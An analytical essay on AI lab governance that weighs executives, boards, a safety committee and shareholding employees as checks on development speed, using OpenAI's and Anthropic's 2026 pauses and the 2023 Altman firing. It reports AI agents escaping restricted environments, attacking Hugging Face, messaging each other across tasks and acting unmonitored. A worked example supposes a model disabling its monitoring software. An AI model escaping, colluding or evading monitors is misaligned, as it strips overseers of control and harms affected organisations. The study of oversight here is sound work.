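People who start AI labs rarely want a quiet life. The takeover studies mostly describe hired managers at established companies, who could do less without losing much. After the same takeover laws, performance fell significantly in industries with little competition and hardly at all in competitive ones. Frontier labs have close rivals, so a lazy chief executive would soon lose customers and staff.

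Mark Zuckerberg is at least as hard to remove as any manager in these studies, yet Meta has expanded rapidly, which is also some evidence against the idea that managers with secure jobs prefer a quiet life.

But some of Gormley and Matsa's findings fit founders. In their 2014 draft, the risk-reducing acquisitions were most common at companies whose insiders owned more shares and whose chief executives were younger. A founder with nearly all their wealth in one lab has the same reason to reduce risk as those insiders.

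That reason is probably weaker for someone with $20 billion, who could lose 40 per cent of it without living any differently. Anthropic's founders kept nearly all of their shares at the listing, which suggests they can tolerate the risk, although they may also have wanted to avoid alarming buyers with a larger sale.

How fast executives want to go also depends on which choice is safer for them. A factory owner can run old plants for years without opening another, but an AI lab that stops improving its models could lose its customers within months, so a founder who fears failure may speed up. The takeover studies are good evidence that managers don't always want to expand, but weak evidence about how fast a lab's founder wants to go.

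### OpenAI's pauses

When a lab pauses, its executives may be more cautious than its owners want, or they may be protecting the owners from lawsuits and lost trust. They may also be trying to slow rivals by building support for rules that would apply to everyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reported that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

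A manager loyal to the owners could easily have made this decision. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the 11-day pause cost the owners $1 billion, and another serious escape would cost them $50 billion in damages and lost business, the pause would only need to cut the chance of an escape by 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

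Owners might even have wanted a longer pause. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and it also shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release usually costs more than delaying a training run, because the company has already paid for much of the work and loses the sales. The owners could still have agreed to shelve it if they expected the model to cause expensive problems.

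OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, says the September pause had a "real competitive cost" but does not estimate it. Brockman owns a large stake, so he shared this cost with the other owners. His support is therefore weak evidence that the pause did not conflict with their interests, though he risked little by praising it two months after it ended.

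The pause did nothing to hold back rivals, and it may have helped them. The November statement looks more like an attempt to slow them, because it asks for shared standards. OpenAI says it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs meet comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. A company that only wanted to slow its rivals would have less reason to give them this information.

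### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's latest delay is more likely to be a case of executives being more cautious than owners would choose to be. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety work is not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve its models to safety and related work, and is moving over 100 more.

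Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic had earlier paused some of its training environments.

Amodei said the pretraining delay did not follow a particular incident, unlike OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic had also dropped its earlier pledge to pause, so the delay was probably voluntary.

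Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's rivals were not waiting. But Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing and should recover some of the lost time.

The delay also protects owners in some ways. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted Amodei's main reasons, which were to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them would get for free what Anthropic's owners had paid for. Shareholders who cared only about money would still want good security. They would also pay for some alignment work, because customers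 don't want a model that disobeys them, but other people would get much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The rise does not necessarily mean that owners approved of the delay, because Amodei's essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because Claude impressed them, despite the delay.

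UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that Anthropic had listed only 11 days earlier. Many shareholders had therefore just chosen a company whose prospectus warned that its mission might cost them money, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the owners of an ordinary lab would respond.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but said that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

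### Calls for everyone to slow down

Amodei had first called for a slower pace in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The other two were common limits among labs in democratic countries and cooperation between governments, including China's. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

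The contest model supports this argument. The table shows gains in billions of dollars, assuming a prize of $100 billion and no risk of disaster. If only lab 1 halves its spending, lab 2 responds by spending whatever is best for its own owners.

| Who halves their spending | Lab 1's owners gain | Lab 2's owners gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Lab 1 only | 22.9 | 41.8 |
| Both labs | 37.5 | 37.5 |

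A manager who cared only about the owners' profits would therefore want both labs to slow down, but would refuse to do it alone. So a chief executive's call for a joint slowdown is no evidence of a conflict with the owners. Slowing down without waiting for rivals is better evidence, unless the pause pays for itself by preventing accidents or theft.

Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators in. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a coordinated slowdown and China criticised it, so supporting one did not commit anyone to much.

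Musk's support is easy to explain by self-interest. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated frontier progress, and a slowdown by the leaders would give xAI a chance to catch up. Hassabis's support did not stop Google from releasing its new models. He may have considered them safe, and as a division head he does not have the final say over Alphabet's plans.

Alberto also mentioned a suspicion that the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's listing. The later delay is hard to explain that way, because Anthropic announced it after it had sold the shares.

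In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to require a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a lab uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules for labs that can afford many lawyers would let established companies write them and keep others out.

The proposals fit this accusation only partly. They apply to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt until it began to catch up. A waiting period would most hurt the labs that rely most on their own models for research, and Anthropic is probably one of them. An established company seeking protection would want compliance alone to shield it from liability, but Amodei opposed that.

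Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody. A lab might make this choice if it wanted to slow its rivals, or if it sincerely wanted a slower race but would fall too far behind by stopping for three months while others carried on.

### How to tell the motives apart

Records of who decided on a pause would be the best evidence of whether executives wanted to go slower than owners, better than Altman's and Amodei's public statements. If a chief executive insisted on a delay over the objections of directors or large investors, the company probably moved more slowly than its owners wanted. If investors or the company's lawyers asked for the delay, the executives were more likely to be protecting the owners' money.

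Share prices would be better evidence of what investors want if a lab announced a delay without other important news. Anthropic may provide such a test in January if it postpones pretraining again. A sharp fall in its share price would suggest that investors wanted it to start, although the price might instead have fallen because they had learned of a security problem.

Executives' motives would also be easier to tell apart if restraint began to hurt the business more. Executives who slow down only to encourage rules for their rivals would probably lose interest once Congress clearly won't pass any. Those protecting owners from liability would probably resume once they had fixed the problem, as OpenAI did in October. Executives who put the mission first would probably be willing to wait even while a rival took their customers.

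A lab can go slower than its owners want and still go too fast for everyone else. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If he is right, the difference between what Anthropic's executives and its shareholders would choose is small compared with the delay that safety requires.

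## Can a board overrule its chief executive?

An executive can go faster or slower than the owners want only if nobody steps in. In most companies, stepping in is the board's job, because directors can reject a chief executive's plans or appoint someone else. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted against him were leaving the board.

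### The board's powers in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money from investors and capped their returns. The nonprofit's board kept final authority over that company and chose its own successors, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein explained in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024). Investors could not vote the directors out.

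The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, so they were not the investors' agents. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. A decision that cost Microsoft, the largest investor, billions of dollars could still have been proper. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computing power that OpenAI used to train and run its models.

### Five days in November

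OpenAI's board had three members who worked at the company (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call, and Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's summary of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

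*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces what happened next. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chair but wanted to keep him as president, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the directors were reportedly trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday they instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

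On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one, and told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had delivered the news to Altman three days earlier, also signed.

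Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Microsoft got a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples at the time. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from Murati. Hao's book describes Murati taking complaints about Altman's management to the board before the dismissal.

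The complaints may have started earlier. According to 中国企业家杂志, Hao found that some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI believed the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access to their technology than Altman had told them.

Toner and McCauley repeated their concerns about Altman's truthfulness when they testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and other witnesses called him dishonest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The case ended without a ruling on whether these claims were true.

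The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's published summary, concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

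Some people close to the company described a wider disagreement. A source cited by Fan and Nguyen said Altman and Brockman favoured commercial products, while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit's mission. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

In November 2026, an interviewer asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. She said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also argued that it would be a bad sign if the future depended on one person being trustworthy.

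Part-time directors learn about most risks from the executives they oversee, so if they can't believe the chief executive, they can't judge whether a model is safe. Still, the published evidence doesn't show that the board tried to slow OpenAI down and lost. The crisis is better evidence of who can win a dispute at a lab than of how fast anyone wanted to go.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) draws the distinction that best explains the outcome. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens.

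In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects would be disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing won't choose one at random and instead accepts the subordinate's recommendation, though the boss could reject it. The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever only he or she knows the facts.

Suppose the directors of a lab learn enough to judge a decision with probability *E*, and the chief executive always knows the facts. The directors' best choice is worth *B* to the mission, while the chief executive's is worth only a fraction α of that. On average the mission gets

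*EB* + (1 − *E*)α*B*.

If *B* is 10, α is 0.4 and the directors learn enough one time in five, the mission's expected payoff is 5.2. The chief executive in effect makes four decisions out of five. If the directors learned enough twice as often, the expected payoff would be 6.4.

Better-informed directors also have a drawback in this model. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. In a simple version, the subordinate's effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, so raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve it. A chief executive in that position might develop fewer products or do less to find out whether a model is dangerous.

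Part of the OpenAI board's problem before the dismissal was a lack of information, and removing an executive it didn't believe was one way to raise *E*. But that doesn't explain why the board reversed its decision. Aghion and Tirole's main model is about information, while these directors lost because other people controlled the staff, computing power and money that made OpenAI worth overseeing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights to the technology to carry on.

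Some invented numbers show how much the staff's threat mattered. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 100 if the staff stayed, and OpenAI under Altman at 60. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the directors would keep an empty company, while the same people did the same work under a board with no duty to the mission. They valued that outcome at 20. If *p* is the chance that the staff would stay, dismissing Altman made sense only if

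100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 60,

which requires *p* to be above one half. On Friday the directors might reasonably have believed that it was. By Monday it was close to zero, and keeping Altman out would have cost the mission 40 points compared with taking him back.

Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. A director with no duty to investors could coherently believe this. The argument for holding firm would have been stronger if a collapse had been likely to stop OpenAI's work, but Microsoft was ready to continue it.

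Employees risked almost nothing by signing the letter, especially once most colleagues had signed, so the number of signatures overstates how many would have left. Microsoft's job offer still made the threat to leave believable. Altman said in November 2026 that he had kept the staff's support because OpenAI had brought together people who shared a mission, and that it was not about him specifically (Infobae, *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales*, 2026). Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell some of their shares. The letter is poor evidence of which motive was stronger, since both were reasons to sign.

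Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that lawyers can design a board that doesn't answer to investors, but they can't stop a lab from needing capital and talented staff. Investors and employees can therefore still push the lab towards profit, whoever appoints the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that ordinary for-profit rivals increase this pressure because they can offer engineers more money and faster progress, and a nonprofit lab that tries to match those offers becomes more like its rivals.

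### Who has which powers now

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, then accepted a different restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has only 26 per cent of the shares but kept control because a special class of stock lets it choose the directors.

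A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains the main terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets out the chief executive's role.

| Who | Power |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors; can veto a change to the mission or a sale of major assets |
| Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors | Must approve the company's actions on safety and security; can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits |
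| Company's board | Oversees the chief executive; may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, on safety and security |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation |
| State attorneys general | Receive notice of major changes; California's can take a dispute over the memorandum to court |

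Some of these powers predate the restructuring. OpenAI (2025) reported eight months earlier, in February, that the committee could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. The restructuring turned that internal arrangement into a promise to two state governments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

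The two boards are supposed to check each other but have mostly the same members. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised to appoint a second director on the same terms within a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took such a position in September 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

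### A possible listing and disputes among leaders

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). It was still unlisted in late October, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*.

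A listing would not by itself let shareholders elect OpenAI's directors. The company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares with that right, with an exception for acquisitions. The Foundation's board could also give up the special stock, but it would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any charter change that ended the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group of critics following the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would also survive a listing.

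Even without votes, public shareholders could make a delay more painful, because the share price would react within minutes and directors and staff would see how much halting a release had cost.

OpenAI's executives have also had disputes with colleagues and staff. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that in August Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending after eight months. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe how Brockman gave way to staff in one case.

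These reports suggest that employees still have considerable authority at OpenAI, and that Brockman does too. NDTV Profit reported that he and Altman played down any friction over their unequal stakes when an interviewer raised it in November. But a board that wanted to replace Altman would also have to consider Brockman, who quit within hours of Altman's firing in 2023.

### A release dispute, step by step

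Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds, two weeks before the release of a new model, that in one run out of 200 the model disables the software that monitors it.

The tester reports this to a manager, who passes it to the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models' risks internally. The group recommends a six-week delay. Altman disagrees because he thinks the existing safeguards are good enough and that a rival will launch first. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision is his.

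The Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman. It can order more safeguards or stop the release, and it cannot legally weigh the lost revenue. If he released the model anyway, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. California's attorney general could sue over a breach of the memorandum, though by then customers would probably be using the model.

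All of this depends on the committee hearing about the problem in time. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the tester insists on a warning, a 90 per cent chance that the advisory group passes on a fair account of it, and an 80 per cent chance that the account reaches the committee before launch. If the committee then acts four times out of five, the chance that it stops the release is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 52 per cent.

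Each link is fairly reliable, but the release goes ahead almost half the time.

Fear of retaliation would make the first link, a firm warning from the tester, less likely. If a tester's job is worth $4 million in future pay and shares, and insisting on a warning carries a 5 per cent chance of losing it, insisting costs an expected $200,000. In October 2026 three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI said the company had used pretexts to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever account is right, colleagues who believed the employees might now put the risk at 20 per cent and the expected cost at $800,000. If that cut the chance of a firm warning from 90 to 60 per cent, the committee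 would stop the release only 35 per cent of the time.

If the committee had staff who worked for it rather than for Altman, and they independently found the problem half the time, the chance of stopping the release would rise from 52 to 66 per cent. If the testers were frightened, it would rise from 35 to 57 per cent. In September 2026, however, *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are all part-time directors.

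Staff who are not afraid to speak up may still fail to warn the board because they don't recognise how serious a problem is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, a team had noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but it did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its evaluations three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack.

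Once the committee knows about a problem, Altman would find it harder to retaliate against its members than against a tester. He could threaten to resign or encourage the staff to protest. But few employees would leave over a six-week delay, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer them all jobs.

### The case that the new design is better

The 2023 board's most drastic power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it put the whole company at risk. The committee can now stop one model without dismissing anyone. Staff and investors would lose much less from such an order than from a dismissal, so they are less likely to revolt, and the committee's formal authority should be closer to real authority.

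Some evidence suggests that this works. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. Fan and Nguyen proposed making such a committee compulsory for AI start-ups.

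The company's own directors must also put the mission first on safety questions, a duty that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation do not have. State officials who have no shares in OpenAI can now compare its conduct with specific written promises. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

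Foundation-owned companies are common in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that they usually perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. However, most foundation-owned companies do not have to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with rivals.

### The case that it is weaker

Before 2025 the mission came first in every decision the company made. Now it comes first only on matters of "safety and security", terms OpenAI has not publicly defined. Doubling spending on data centres might intensify the race more than any single release, yet the directors could treat it as an ordinary business matter and weigh shareholders' returns. If the Foundation thought the company was racing too hard in this way, it would probably have to threaten to replace the directors, which could bring back the dangers of 2023.

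Investors and the Foundation also have more to lose from caution than they did when OpenAI capped investors' returns. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. The law requires the committee to ignore this loss, but its members know how much good the money could do. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

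Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. But if most directors think the Foundation's job is to make grants and the company's is to ensure safety, they will rarely look for problems that executives haven't brought to them.

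The new design is probably better than the old one at stopping a particular model that the committee already knows is dangerous. It is weaker at controlling OpenAI's overall pace. The July attack took place during an evaluation, before the committee had a release to halt. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops its models, but to use it in time, the directors would have needed to hear in May or June about events whose importance OpenAI's own staff had missed.

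## Do employees with shares restrain a lab?

Employees' threat to quit brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and the same threat could in principle work against an executive who was moving too fast. A lab can't quickly replace its best researchers, so they can halt its work by leaving. But many of them own shares, and a fight over safety could make those shares worth less.

### What it costs to walk out

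Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them by staying for a set time. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and gives up the rest. Staff at a private company can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, who could each sell up to a fifth of their shares, for at most $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

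Suppose ten researchers threaten to quit unless their lab accepts a six-week delay that would cost it $250 million. Losing all ten would cost the lab $1 billion, so managers who believe the threat should agree to the delay. Researchers who move to a rival will speed up that rival's work, so their threat slows the race only if the managers give way or the researchers stop building frontier models altogether.

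Now suppose a mass walkout would cut the share price by 30 per cent. The table shows how many millions of dollars the walkout would cost three participants before and after they sell all their vested shares.

| Employee | Unvested shares | Vested shares | Cost before the sale | Cost after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Third-year researcher | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
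| Veteran | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Before a share sale, the financial reasons to keep quiet should therefore outweigh employees' power to stop work. After it, that power should matter more, but mainly for veterans. New hires are no freer than before. (Managers also have the most to fear from a walkout just before a sale, but the staff would share the damage.)

An upcoming share sale can even make employees want more speed than the owners do. Suppose an early release would raise a $100 share to $110 in time for the sale, but the risk of a later accident would then lower its expected value to $95. Employees would gain $10 on each share they sell and lose $5 on each one they keep, so they would favour the release only if they could sell more than a third of their shares.

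### The share sale in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares would have lost $1 million if the valuation had halved. That gave staff a strong reason to sign the letter demanding his return, and the sale went ahead after he came back.

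It is much harder to say how many people signed for that reason. Some were loyal to Altman or to each other. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a view Fortune (2023) described as widely held inside the company. Others distrusted the board, which had given them almost no explanation. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, but Fortune (2023) doubted that this would calm the staff.

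Comparing employees who had many shares with those who had few would help separate these motives, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The revolt did nothing to restrain OpenAI, whatever the employees' motives were.

### Exit agreements

The unity lasted about six months. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) covers a series of departures in May 2024, including those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people.

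In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within about a week OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

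Employees lose their unvested shares when they leave, and these agreements also made it costly to speak afterward. The veteran in the table would give up $0.5 million by resigning, but could have lost another $10 million by refusing to sign. A threat of that size can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported that they argued they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account without effective government oversight, and that they asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

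OpenAI's reversal made it safer for former staff to talk about the company's decisions, but it gave current staff no new power over those decisions. It also did not protect current employees' jobs or unvested shares, which is why the 2026 claims about retaliation at OpenAI matter.

### Why Brockman backed down

The 2026 dispute between OpenAI's staff and its president, Greg Brockman, was about political donations. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

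OpenAI employees complained to the global affairs team about the company's links to the fund and about some of the company's own policy work. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the relationship, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject, Lovely reported. In the post, OpenAI criticised some of the fund's tactics and said no outside political group spoke for it.

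The Brockmans had also pledged a second $25 million, but by 1 October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give it, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

This is decent evidence that employees can change a senior executive's behaviour, but the concession saved Brockman $25 million and cost OpenAI no revenue. Employees also had no money to lose by winning the argument. If they had instead won a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, an employee with $5 million of shares would have lost $50,000.

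The fund also still has plenty of money. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, which has a stake in OpenAI, gave it a combined $50 million. Three weeks after the news about Brockman, the fund was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Employees may also have been too easily reassured in June. Two technical researchers welcomed the blog post, but Transformer found that the post left out Lehane's part in setting up the fund. The head of an affiliated group had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, though OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Staff depend on their executives for information, much as directors do.

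### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

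The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask their own labs to slow down. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that they also acknowledged no lab could risk slowing down alone.

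Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools. Employees who signed were therefore mostly agreeing with their bosses, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would be willing to oppose them.

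Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have wanted to avoid publicity. But almost a quarter withheld their names from a statement that their leaders supported, so even fewer employees would probably sign a demand to cancel a release.

The statement may have had some effect as a public signal. Executives who want a joint slowdown can cite it to governments, and those who don't will find it harder to claim that researchers see no need for one. These effects on policy would change training and releases only if governments acted.

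### Resigning before shares vest

Resigning is a more convincing protest than signing a letter if the employee loses money by leaving. Someone who gives up $4 million in unvested shares to warn the public is probably sincere, though the warning may still be wrong. The resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity if a rival lab replaces the lost shares or if the employee was about to leave anyway.

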